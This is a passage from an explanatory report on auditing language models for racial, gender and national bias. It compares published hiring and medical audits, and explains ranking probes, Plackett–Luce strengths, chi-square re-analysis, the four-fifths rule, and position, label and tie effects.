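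Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from alignment, the later stage of training in which developers adjust how a model responds. They base this partly on a correlation between the race and gender gaps, since one adjustment could shift a model towards both minority and female candidates. But the correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the two gaps are practically unrelated across the other 12 models. Claude 3 Haiku, with the largest gender gap, had no clear racial gap, and Llama-3.1-8B, with the largest racial gap, favoured women by only 0.84 points. Alignment may still be the cause, but the audit did not test any model before and after that stage.

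### Audits that disagree about direction

Researchers had run swaps on language models for more than two years before Gao and colleagues' work, without agreeing on which groups the models favour. Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a loan. The model was more likely to approve women and non-White people than White men. It was less likely to approve people over 60. The racial preference was clearest when the prompt stated the person's race. It was much smaller when only a name suggested race, and for Black names the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

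Gaebler and colleagues found differences in a similar direction in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Taken together, the models tended to rate the women's versions of the Texas applications moderately higher than the men's, and generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions above the White ones. The racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models.

Salinas and colleagues found the opposite. Across most of their scenarios, GPT-4's advice was worse for people with Black names and for women, and worst for Black women. The main exception was basketball, where the model ranked players with Black names higher. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and models from Google, Meta and Mistral gave similar results.

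Lippens also found small penalties for minority names. Every other group scored between 0.96 and 2.42 points out of 100 below applicants with Dutch names. These groups included White Americans, which suggests that part of the penalty was for having a foreign name in a Dutch-language application. But Black American names scored 0.88 points below White American names, even though neither set was Dutch.

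In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score ten résumés for ten occupations under 32 names, 50 times each, with three different instructions. When they asked for an overall rating out of 100, White names scored 0.75 points higher than Hispanic names, 0.91 higher than Black names and 1.14 higher than Asian names. They detected no effect of race when they asked how likely the model would be to interview or hire the person.

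An and colleagues found mixed results. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rates in many of their tests, but Black women did better than average in three of the five models. The difference between the most and least accepted groups ranged from 1.60 percentage points in Llama2-70b to 3.78 in GPT-3.5.

| Audit | Models | What the prompt contained | Answer | Groups with better results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
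| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | A paragraph about the person | Probability of yes | Women and non-White people |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | A real résumé and interview | Rating, 1 to 5 | Women and, generally, minorities |
| Salinas and colleagues | GPT-4 and five others | One to several sentences | Money, chances or rank | White people and men, mostly |
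| An and colleagues | Llama 2 (three sizes), Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 | A name, with or without a job title and a phrase on qualifications | Email accepting or rejecting | Mixed; Hispanic men often last |
| Lippens | GPT-3.5 | A vacancy and a CV, in Dutch | Score, 1 to 100 | Dutch names; White over Black Americans |
| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | A job description and a résumé | Score, 1 to 100 | White names, with one instruction of three |

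### Model generation, task or prompt

Vohra and Ravikiran point out that these audits differ in their models, texts, cues and measures at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one choice. The comparison can still rule out some simple explanations.

The age of the model does not explain the disagreement. Claude 2.0 and the GPT-3.5-turbo tested by Gao and colleagues both date from 2023, but Claude favoured minorities while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each appear on both sides of the table. Salinas and colleagues found women worse off with a preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023, while the Texas audit found them better off with one from January 2024. OpenAI could have changed the model's behaviour between those versions, but that is unlikely to explain all the disagreements.

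The task is a more likely explanation, particularly how much information the prompt contains besides the name. Salinas and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 three different amounts of information. When they added the bicycle's make, model and year, the average offers rose to $342 for White names and $338 for Black names. When they also added a published valuation of $500, both averages were $394. If the prompt contains little besides the name, the model may rely on its associations with that name.

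More information did not always reduce the gap, however. For a house with no description, GPT-4's average offers to sellers with Black and White names were close, at $351,640 and $348,488 respectively. After the researchers added the size and location, the offers were $275,710 and $302,528. In some replies the model had assumed that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. A listed price of $500,000 removed the difference, so the gap seems to depend on whether the prompt contains a number that nearly determines the answer.

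A few words about the applicant can reverse a gap between groups. In the audit by An and colleagues, Llama2-13b accepted 34.8 per cent of Black women and 30.6 per cent of White men when the prompt left out qualifications. When the prompt described the applicants as somewhat qualified, the model accepted 33.1 per cent of Black women and 37.1 per cent of White men. The names and the design were the same in both cases. Two research teams that each used only one of these prompts could have published results that appeared to contradict each other.

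Lippens found penalties for minorities even with complete CVs, as did Armstrong and colleagues, so the amount of detail in the prompt can't fully explain why results differ between audits. The occupation might also matter. Armstrong and colleagues found signs that GPT-3.5 favoured the groups already common in a job, and Gaebler and colleagues tested only teaching, where most workers are women. That could explain why the women's applications did well. It can't explain the racial result, because most American teachers are White and the models generally favoured minorities. The diversity of the Texas district wasn't responsible either, since GPT-3.5 produced much the same gaps after the researchers replaced it with a mostly White district in West Virginia.

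The wording of the instruction has had smaller effects. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their questions in several styles, including a list of pros and cons, an emotional plea and a sloppy message full of typing errors. The emotional version increased the gaps and a formal list of bullet points reduced them, but neither changed their direction. In the audit by Armstrong and colleagues, the choice between "rate" and "interview" determined whether a racial gap was detectable, but not its direction. Burema, Schuth and colleagues, in *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*, found that all four models they tested on hiring decisions were sensitive to how the prompt was written.

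Instructions about discrimination can have a larger effect, but not reliably. When Tamkin and colleagues added that the law forbids considering protected characteristics, Claude 2.0's preferences shrank to a small fraction of what they had been, and its decisions otherwise stayed much the same. When Gaebler and colleagues added a reminder to follow the guidelines of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, GPT-3.5 still favoured the same groups. An employer who adds such a sentence to a screening prompt would have to repeat the audit to find out whether it worked.

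The model and the task probably both affect the direction of the gap, while wording mostly affects its size. Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence for the model's effect, because they changed only the model, and An and colleagues provide the best evidence for the effect of wording, because they changed only a few words about the applicant. Neither result lets us predict the direction of the gap for a new model on a new task.

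### A test outside hiring

In medicine, by contrast, the human bias that a model might reproduce has a known direction. In the United States, doctors treat pain less aggressively in Black and Hispanic patients than in White ones. An early audit of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a set of cases called Q-Pain found that the models' treatment decisions also differed between groups defined by race and gender.

In November 2026, Young and Matthews followed their small test of four open-weight models with a much wider one. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with step-by-step reasoning on or off, on 50 clinician-written Q-Pain cases and six of their own. Each case appeared under eight identities, combining four races and two sexes, which were indicated by either a label or a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on opioid treatment.

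The researchers matched answers more closely than most auditors do. They compared the model's answer for each patient with its answer for a White man with the same case, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the random part of a model's word choices) for both. This removes some of the random variation between requests.

None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. When the correction was applied within each model separately, a few differences remained, and those favoured Black patients. The results for the pain ratings also ruled out any gap as large as one point out of ten. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 comparisons were within a quarter of a point.

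As in the smaller test, the results for opioid decisions were much less precise than those for ratings, because a yes or no from a few cases contains much less information. Treatment decisions matter more to the patient than ratings do. The models also answered a single fixed prompt in a rigid format, and Young and Matthews had used a language model to draft their own six cases, which no clinician reviewed.

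The differences between models were far larger than any between patients. The White male reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the configuration. Differences in the software running the models and in the format of the prompts may explain some of that range. Still, a hospital's choice of model could change a patient's treatment much more than the patient's race did in any of the models.

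## How ranking probes work

Ranking probes test for bias when applicants compete with each other. Most employers have more applicants than interview slots, so an applicant's result depends partly on who else applied.

### From a bundle to an order

The auditor first gathers a set of applications that are about equally good. Lukk used two, four or five requests for financial aid at a time, while Bloomberg reporters used eight résumés.

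The auditor can assign the names and the order at random for each prompt and rely on a large number of prompts to even out any differences between the applications. A fixed rotation achieves the same balance with far fewer. With four résumés and four names, four prompts are enough:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Résumé A, Claire | Résumé B, Keisha | Résumé C, Marisol | Résumé D, Grace |
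| 2 | Résumé B, Marisol | Résumé A, Grace | Résumé D, Claire | Résumé C, Keisha |
| 3 | Résumé C, Grace | Résumé D, Marisol | Résumé A, Keisha | Résumé B, Claire |
| 4 | Résumé D, Keisha | Résumé C, Claire | Résumé B, Grace | Résumé A, Marisol |

Each name appears once on every résumé and once in every position in the list. This arrangement is a Graeco-Latin square, and Lukk used squares from this family to build the disguised bundles. The design balances position because, in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference did.

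The auditor then prompts the model to rank the items, usually in a format that a program can read. Lukk asked the models to rank the requests by priority, gave them no role, and repeated the prompt once if the program could not read the reply. Each of the 14 models ranked 840 bundles.

A single ranking reveals almost nothing about bias, because a strict ranking always puts one résumé first, whether or not the model has a preference. In separate requests, two identical résumés can both get a yes. Auditors therefore look for a pattern over hundreds of rankings. At a temperature of zero, a model mostly returns the same ranking for the same prompt, so auditors vary the names and the order of the résumés in the prompt instead of just repeating the request.

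### Three ways to summarise the rankings

The simplest summary is the top-pick share, which is how often a candidate is ranked first. It suits an employer with one job to fill but ignores every rank below first. The mean rank is the average of a candidate's ranks, counting first as 1, so a lower number is better. If the model has no preference among four candidates, each one's mean rank should be about 2.5.

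Top-pick share and mean rank can disagree. Suppose Keisha comes first in 40 per cent of rankings of four candidates and last in the other 60 per cent. Her top-pick share is above an equal share of 25 per cent, but her mean rank is 2.8, which is worse than the average of 2.5. She would get more interviews than average if employers interviewed only the top candidate, but fewer if they interviewed the top three.

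The Plackett–Luce model, which goes back to work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, uses the whole order. It gives each candidate a positive number called a strength. A candidate's chance of coming first, in the form that *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) uses, is that candidate's strength divided by the sum of everyone's:

P(i comes first) = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

where wᵢ is the strength of candidate i and K is the number of candidates. For second place, the winner drops out and the same rule applies to the rest, and so on down the list. The probability of a complete order is the product of these chances, as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) explains. With only two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to analyse paired comparisons.

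Suppose Claire has a strength of 5, Keisha 3 and Marisol 2. Claire comes first with probability 5/10. If she does, Keisha comes second with probability 3/(3 + 2) = 3/5. The order Claire, Keisha, Marisol therefore has a probability of 5/10 × 3/5 = 30 per cent. Working through all six possible orders gives the following results:

| Candidate | Strength | Top-pick share | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
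| Claire | 5 | 50% | 1.66 |
| Keisha | 3 | 30% | 2.03 |
| Marisol | 2 | 20% | 2.31 |

An auditor starts with the rankings and finds the strengths that make them most probable. If names make no difference, the estimated strengths should be about equal.

Rankings are worth analysing in more than one way. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked language models after talking to them. The researchers analysed first places alone, then treated each ranking as a series of choices, and then fitted a Plackett–Luce model.

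The Plackett–Luce model relies on two assumptions that an audit can easily violate. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) points out that the standard version assumes everyone doing the ranking agrees about the strengths. An auditor who pools language models with opposite preferences may therefore estimate equal strengths and miss both preferences. The model also assumes that a single strength can describe each candidate, which fails for a candidate like Keisha in the earlier example, who comes either first or last. In a Plackett–Luce model, the candidate who comes first most often also has the best mean rank.

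### Bloomberg's test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Bloomberg's *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024) is probably the best-known ranking probe. Reporters chose four real job descriptions from Fortune 500 companies, for a financial analyst, a software engineer, an HR specialist and a retail manager. They had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés for each job and edited them to match in education, years of experience and latest job title. They also compiled 800 names from North Carolina voter records and census data, 100 for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders.

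For each ranking, the reporters took one name from each of the eight groups, assigned the names to the résumés at random and shuffled the order. They asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to rank the candidates, and repeated this about 1,000 times for each job. If names made no difference, each group would come first about 12.5 per cent of the time.

The reporters found that the names ranked first most often differed by job. Names typical of Black people were the least likely to come first for the analyst and software engineering jobs. The Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems* reports that, for the analyst job, names typical of Asian women came first more than twice as often as names typical of Black men. For the HR job, names typical of Hispanic women came first nearly twice as often as those of any group of men. In the most quoted result, names typical of Black women came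 first for the software job 11 per cent of the time, 36 per cent less often than those of the group that came first most often.

The reporters had not tested whether chance could explain these differences, according to Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, an article for the interview-practice company interviewing.io. Lerner took Bloomberg's published counts and applied a chi-square test to each combination of job and model. The test adds up how far the groups are from their expected counts:

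χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is the number of times a group came first and E is the expected 125. The larger the total, the less likely it is that an unbiased ranker would have produced the counts. The p-value is the probability that such a ranker would produce a total at least as large:

| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| Software engineer | 0.47 | 0.17 |
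| HR specialist | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Retail manager | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Only two of the eight results are below the usual threshold of 0.05, both for GPT-3.5. (Lerner's text gives 0.24 instead of 0.17 for GPT-4 and software engineering, but neither is significant.)

The software engineering figures from Bloomberg and Lerner seem incompatible. If 11 per cent is 36 per cent below the best group, the best group must have come first about 11 / 0.64 = 17.2 per cent of the time, or 172 times in 1,000. That group alone would add (172 − 125)² / 125 = 17.7 to the chi-square total. Adding the 110 first places for Black women and dividing the rest evenly among the other six groups gives a total of about 20.8 and a p-value of 0.004. Any other division would make the total larger. But a p-value of 0.47 corresponds to a total of about 6.6, so no group could have come first more than about 152 times.

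Rounding does not explain the conflict, because even the most favourable rounding of Bloomberg's percentages gives a p-value below 0.05. The 17.2 per cent also does not fit either of Lerner's p-values for GPT-4. Lerner defends the null result by pointing out, correctly, that an unbiased ranker will often put some group first only 11 per cent of the time. With eight groups, the one ranked first least often would average about 10.9 per cent. But an unbiased ranker would produce the highest figure, 17 per cent, in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The two calculations may rest on different sets of rankings, or one may contain a mistake. Lerner asked Bloomberg to clarify its findings before publishing. Neither figure for this job is safe to cite until someone recounts the rankings.

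Lerner's headline was that "ChatGPT isn't racist", but the re-analysis confirms large differences between groups for GPT-3.5 in two of the four jobs. For GPT-4, Lerner concedes that 10,000 rankings might have revealed a bias that 1,000 did not. The test is also weak at finding a specific difference because it checks for any departure from equality among eight groups. If most of the variation in GPT-4's HR rankings was between men and women, a test comparing only men with women would have been much more likely to detect it.

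Lerner also compared ChatGPT with human recruiters, but the comparison doesn't show that either was less biased. Lerner calculated that Black candidates lost 1.5 percentage points in Bloomberg's data, and concluded that ChatGPT was less biased because recruiters in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters contacted Black applicants 2.1 points less often. The two figures measure different outcomes, top-pick shares and callbacks, and have different baselines. A loss of 1.5 points from an expected 12.5 per cent is 12 per cent of a candidate's chances, compared with about 9 per cent for the applicants in the field experiment.

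### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Bloomberg's "36 per cent less often" equals an impact ratio of 0.64, with top-pick share as the selection rate. American regulators have long used a threshold of 0.8. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines that contain this threshold, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The commission said this would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

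The rule is a poor test for a ranking probe with many groups. It compares the lowest share with the highest, and in any finite number of rankings some group will be unlucky and another lucky. The more groups there are, the further apart those two are likely to be. The following approximate figures are for a ranker that picks the winner completely at random, 1,000 times:

| Groups in each ranking | Expected share for each group | Average ratio of lowest to highest | Chance that the ratio is below 0.8 |
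|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.95 | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.88 | 6% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.78 | 65% |

With eight groups and 1,000 rankings, an unbiased ranker would typically place the lowest group first about 109 times and the highest about 141 times, a ratio of about 0.77. It would therefore fail the four-fifths rule about two times in three. With 10,000 rankings, the average ratio would rise to about 0.92, and a failure by chance would be extremely unlikely. Auditors need to report the number of groups and rankings with any impact ratio.

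A selection-rate ratio can also fall below 0.8 because of how the question is asked. Chen and Xiao found a ratio of 0.39 when models had to choose a winner, but the disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

Pooling results creates the opposite risk of hiding a disparity. Fortune (2026) reported on a Stanford study of a real hiring algorithm, in which researchers applied the rule to each job separately. The algorithm fell below the threshold for Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of jobs, and those jobs had received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. Combining the jobs into occupational groups hid this. However, these were real applicants, whose qualifications may have differed. Each job also had far fewer applicants than the pooled data, so chance will have affected its ratio more.

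### Rankings built from separate scores

Researchers can also rank candidates without putting two of them in the same prompt. Keita and colleagues had already collected a separate salary estimate for each of the twelve versions of a résumé, so they ranked the versions by salary. They counted a version as shortlisted if it had the highest salary, alone or tied, so the twelve shortlist rates can add up to more than 100 per cent. To check whether the same versions consistently ranked highest, they used Friedman's test, which compares average ranks across résumés. They also calculated Kendall's W, which runs from 0 when the résumés show no common order to 1 when they all produce the same order.

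Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, built rankings in a similar way with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models scored 572 CVs from 11 occupations, one at a time, against a fixed list of criteria, and the researchers ranked the CVs within each occupation, in pools of 41 to 65. They then added a name or an explicit statement of gender, ethnicity or origin to one CV, had the model score it again, and kept the other scores unchanged. This shows how many places the candidate gained or lost, and whether anyone dropped out of the top five.

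Neither model showed a statistically significant change in average rank for any group. Even so, between 24.5 and 50 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's top-five candidates dropped out, depending on the cue, compared with 3.7 to 14.8 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. To measure ordinary variation, the researchers scored the unchanged CVs seven times. On average, a single run's top five left out 29.6 per cent of the candidates on Luna's average shortlist and 18.3 per cent of those on Sol's.

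Most of the movement could therefore be noise. The comparison is only approximate, because every candidate's score could change between the seven runs, while the name test changed one score at a time. This difference may be why adding a name appeared to change Sol's shortlist less than rerunning the model did.

Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. JEV's scores hardly varied between runs, which let the researchers detect much smaller effects. Compared with the original CV, a White name lowered a candidate by 0.24 places on average, while a Black name raised a candidate by 0.03. The difference between the two, about a quarter of a place in a pool of at least 41, is the relevant figure for racial bias, because each number alone includes the effect of adding any name.

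### Ranking by retrieval

An employer with thousands of applications may use a retrieval system, which works much like a search engine. An embedding model converts each résumé and the job description into long lists of numbers. The system then ranks the résumés by how similar their lists are to the job description's.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, all built on Mistral-7B. They used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé, combining a first name associated with Black or White men or women with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. They then selected the 10 per cent of résumés most similar to each job description and used a chi-square test to check whether the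 groups appeared equally often among them.

The researchers ran one test of racial bias for each combination of model and occupation, 27 in total. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9 per cent of the gender tests and women's in 11.1 per cent. White men's names beat Black men's names in all 27. (The 85.1 per cent is about 23 tests out of 27, but 8.6 per cent does not correspond to a whole number of tests, so the published race figures may include more than one selection threshold.)

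The University of Washington (2024) announced that the system preferred White-associated names "85% of the time". A later summary for Brookings made clear that this meant 85% of tests, though the wording could suggest that White candidates won 85 out of every 100 comparisons. If a model filled its shortlists with 52 per cent White names and 48 per cent Black names in every occupation, then with enough résumés every test would be significant and the headline figure would be 100 per cent. The number of significant tests measures how consistent a preference is, while the difference in selection rates measures how large it is.

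The direction of the result also depended on how common the names were. For the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they used White names as rare as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent.

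Neither set of names is clearly the right one. The first is closer to a real applicant pool, where common White names appear often. The second reduces the chance that a gap reflects familiarity with the names instead of race, but its rarer White names include Wilbert and Bennie, which are not typical of White applicants today. The main result is reasonable evidence that these three models would have put Black applicants at a disadvantage in practice, but much weaker evidence that race, rather than familiarity with the name, was the cause.

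*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, November 2026) looks more closely at how a name affects a retrieval score. Kong used ColBERTv2, which compares each word in a search with each word in a document. Each search word contributes the similarity of its best match in the document, and the score is the sum of those contributions. Subtracting each search word's contribution for one version of a document from its contribution for another shows which words account for a change in score.

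Kong searched for experienced people in 33 professions and swapped 120 pairs of names in 14 short profiles, for a total of 55,440 tests. In one search for an experienced doctor, the same profile scored 2.47 with the name Neha and 2.72 with the name Jasmine. The word "doctor" had almost no effect on the difference, and its small effect was in Neha's favour.

In a smaller comparison that included other kinds of edits, swapping names between racial groups changed the retrieval score by 11.4 per cent on average. Replacing Emily with an invented word such as "Zephyrox" changed it by 13.7 per cent, while replacing one number word with another changed it by only 1.5 per cent. The score was therefore about as sensitive to strings that belong to no group as it was to names. Group, particularly gender, predicted some of the variation between names, but spelling predicted it about as well.

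An auditor of a retrieval system should therefore include swaps between names from the same group and swaps with invented names, or risk mistaking this general sensitivity for racial bias. Kong tested one model with a non-standard set-up and only five word pairs for each kind of edit, so the exact percentages may not apply to other systems. The study also measured changes in score, not rank.

### Ranking countries or groups directly

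Some researchers leave out the applications and have a model rank the groups themselves, for example by asking which of several countries is the least cooperative. An unbiased model should show no preference between matched résumés, but countries have no matched content, and nobody would expect them all to behave identically. The researcher therefore has to supply a reference order and measure bias as the distance from it.

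Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, used ranking probes on the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. In one test, they asked the model which of two members was more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible" in carrying out one of the Council's eight functions. They asked about every pair in both orders and ranked the countries by how often the model chose them. In another test, the model ranked all five by their contribution to a topic such as human rights or by how badly they had acted. The October 2026 study covered four older models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B, a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and Qwen3-30B.

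Choi and colleagues built the reference order from votes on draft resolutions that the Council had not adopted. A vote in favour earned a country 0.5 points, an abstention 0 and a vote against −1. They weighted each vote by a language model's judgement of how relevant the resolution was to the function or topic. They also gave a country less credit for supporting resolutions in areas where it had sponsored many. China came first in the reference order for six of the seven topics, and the United States came last or second to last in all seven.

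Compared with this order, three of the four models placed China too low and the United States too high in all seven topics, and the fourth, Qwen3, did so in six. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a bias against China and in favour of the United States.

However, the reference order makes that result more likely, because a country in first place can only move down and one in last place can only move up. A model that ranked the five countries at random would, on average, place China below its reference position in about five of the seven topics and the United States above its own in about five. The models exceeded this baseline, but by much less than a score of seven out of seven suggests. The reference order also depends on debatable choices, such as counting an abstention as neutral and using only failed resolutions, many of which failed because a permanent member vetoed them.

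Another test used a more objective reference, the real voting record. Choi and colleagues asked each model to vote on 66 failed resolutions as a country's representative, then compared the answers with the country's real votes. All four models predicted more support from the United States, Britain and France than those countries gave. For China, GPT-4o-mini predicted far more opposition than the record shows, but the other three models predicted somewhat more support. The apparent bias against China in those three models' rankings did not appear in this test.

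## List order, labels and ties

When Keisha's application is the only one in a prompt, the model's answer can depend on her résumé, her name and the instruction. In a ranking probe, it can also depend on her place in the list, any label such as "Candidate B", and the applications around hers. A position effect is a change in her result caused by her place in the list.

Position matters most when the auditor shows identical résumés and allows no ties, because only names and positions can then affect the ranking systematically. Suppose a model slightly prefers Claire to Keisha but more strongly prefers whichever résumé is listed first. If the auditor runs both orders, each woman ranks first once, just as she would if names made no difference.

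### Forced orders and ties

One solution is to let the model rank applications equally. Vohra and Ravikiran included the sentence "Equal ranks are permitted if applications warrant equal priority" in their ranking prompt. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. All five gave equal ranks to all the applications in a bundle whenever it showed one application under four names or the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They never tied applications of different quality.

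Some models decline to choose even without that option. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), researchers described two candidates with the same adjectives in a different order and asked which one the model preferred. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time because nothing distinguished the candidates, and GPT-4o sometimes refused, so an auditor who discards such refusals will undercount ties.

A forced order doesn't show whether a model strongly prefers one candidate or chose arbitrarily. A prompt that allows ties can hide small preferences, since a model that slightly prefers Claire might still rate the two equal. The choice of prompt can greatly change the result. Chen and Xiao's impact ratio of 0.39 disappeared once the models could declare a tie. If an employer's software always produces a strict shortlist, an audit with forced orders is closer to how the employer will use the model.

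Auditors can sometimes recover a small preference from forced choices by raising the temperature. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) explain why in *Fragile Preferences*, using an example that also applies to two candidates named Claire and Keisha. If a model scores Claire's application at 5.1 and Keisha's at 5.0, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first, the first candidate always wins at a temperature of zero. If a higher temperature then adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first candidate's score, Claire wins 87.5 per cent of the time when she is first and 37.5 per cent when she is second, an average of 62.5 per cent across the two orders.

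The researchers found such preferences in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They first had the models choose paint colours for a child's room, a task that involves no race or gender. At a temperature of zero, position almost completely determined the choice in all 12 combinations of model and colour quality. At a temperature of one, a significant preference for a colour appeared in eight of the 12. An audit at a temperature of zero can therefore show equal results for two names even when the model prefers one.

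### How much position matters

Early studies found very large position effects. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) presented three candidates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all six possible orders. The prompts were meant to give one candidate an even chance, but GPT-4's probability of choosing that candidate was often close to zero or one, depending on the order.

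Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. With three résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the middle one at three of the four quality levels. An auditor therefore cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed bonus for first place. Position also had a larger effect than gender in all three models tested.

The best evidence on recent models comes from Vohra and Ravikiran's September 2026 audit, which measured the effect of list position in disguised bundles from hiring, lending and medical triage. Being listed first improved an application's rank by an average of 0.11 places (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations of rank, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect.

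Being listed first appears to matter about twice as much as the largest of the twelve estimated demographic effects, but the difference is too uncertain to tell which is larger. It is estimated at 0.045 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.167 to +0.057. The interval is lopsided because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, and resampling the data to calculate the interval exaggerates this further. Being listed first did help, whereas no demographic effect on the rankings was distinguishable from zero after correcting for the number of tests.

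### Labels and fixed answers

Labels can create a gap between groups even when the auditor has balanced the order. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs, and they picked the first one 63.5 per cent of the time. In one version, Rozado hid the names and called every man "Candidate A" and every woman "Candidate B". The models chose Candidate A 52.3 per cent of the time, which could have been mistaken for a small bias in favour of men. When Rozado gave each label to men and women equally often, the gap disappeared.

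Moving an option in a list usually changes its label as well as its place. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde separated the two in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (November 2026), an audit of 1,638,000 decisions by eight decision models, including JEV, and four general language models. One test used BBQ questions with three possible answers, such as "poor people", "rich people" and "can't answer". Swapping the first two answers changed the model's choice in 0 to 72.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question. Rerunning ten of the configurations with the answers in the same order changed only 0.52 per cent of decisions, so randomness explains very little of this.

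Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small general model, had the highest figure, while JEV never exceeded 2.1 per cent. Von, a decision model designed to ignore answer order, never changed its choice. For five of the decision models, the researchers also swapped the letters A and B while leaving the answers in place. The table shows how often each change altered the model's choice on questions about rich and poor people.

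| Model | Swapping the answers | Exchanging only the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Von | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JEV | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Clef-flash | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Clef | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Laya | 28.8% | 8.7% |

Letter labels seem to cause most of the instability in Clef and Clef-flash, while position in the list seems to cause most of it in Laya. An auditor who rotates the names but always labels the list A to D cannot tell whether the label or the position is responsible.

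Averaging over both orders can also make a model that ignores the content look neutral. In another test, Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed each model two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes practically every time, so it identified the more stereotypical sentence with a probability of 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average is almost 0.5, the same as for a model with no preference. GPT-oss-20b scored 0.826 and 0.807, so its answers did depend on the content. The researchers interpreted this as endorsement of stereotypes, but the test asked models to recognise stereotypes, which they can do without endorsing them.

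### Ratings and questions with a right answer

Rating applications one at a time removes the effect of list order, but the order of the rating scale can also affect the results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten models rate the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", and relabelled the worked examples in the prompt to match. The reversal changed 8.5 per cent of ratings for GPT-5.4, the least affected model, and 19.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick, the most affected. Rearranging or moving the worked examples changed up to 61.5 per cent of ratings.

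These figures are for a temperature of zero. At 0.7, six of the ten models changed significantly more ratings when the scale was reversed than when the same prompt was repeated. Wang and colleagues tried two published statistical corrections on a smaller model, and neither reduced the effect.

In a bias audit, the order of a scale matters less than the order of candidates. Both versions of a résumé in a counterfactual swap are rated on the same scale, so its direction creates a gap only if it affects one name more than the other. In a ranking, only one candidate can be listed first, so list order can create a gap by itself.

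Larger models and step-by-step reasoning often reduce position effects. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to exam questions between options A and D. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by as much as 56.9 percentage points, while GPT-5.2's varied by 2.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the prompt. The answer's position had almost no effect on models that reasoned at length before answering.

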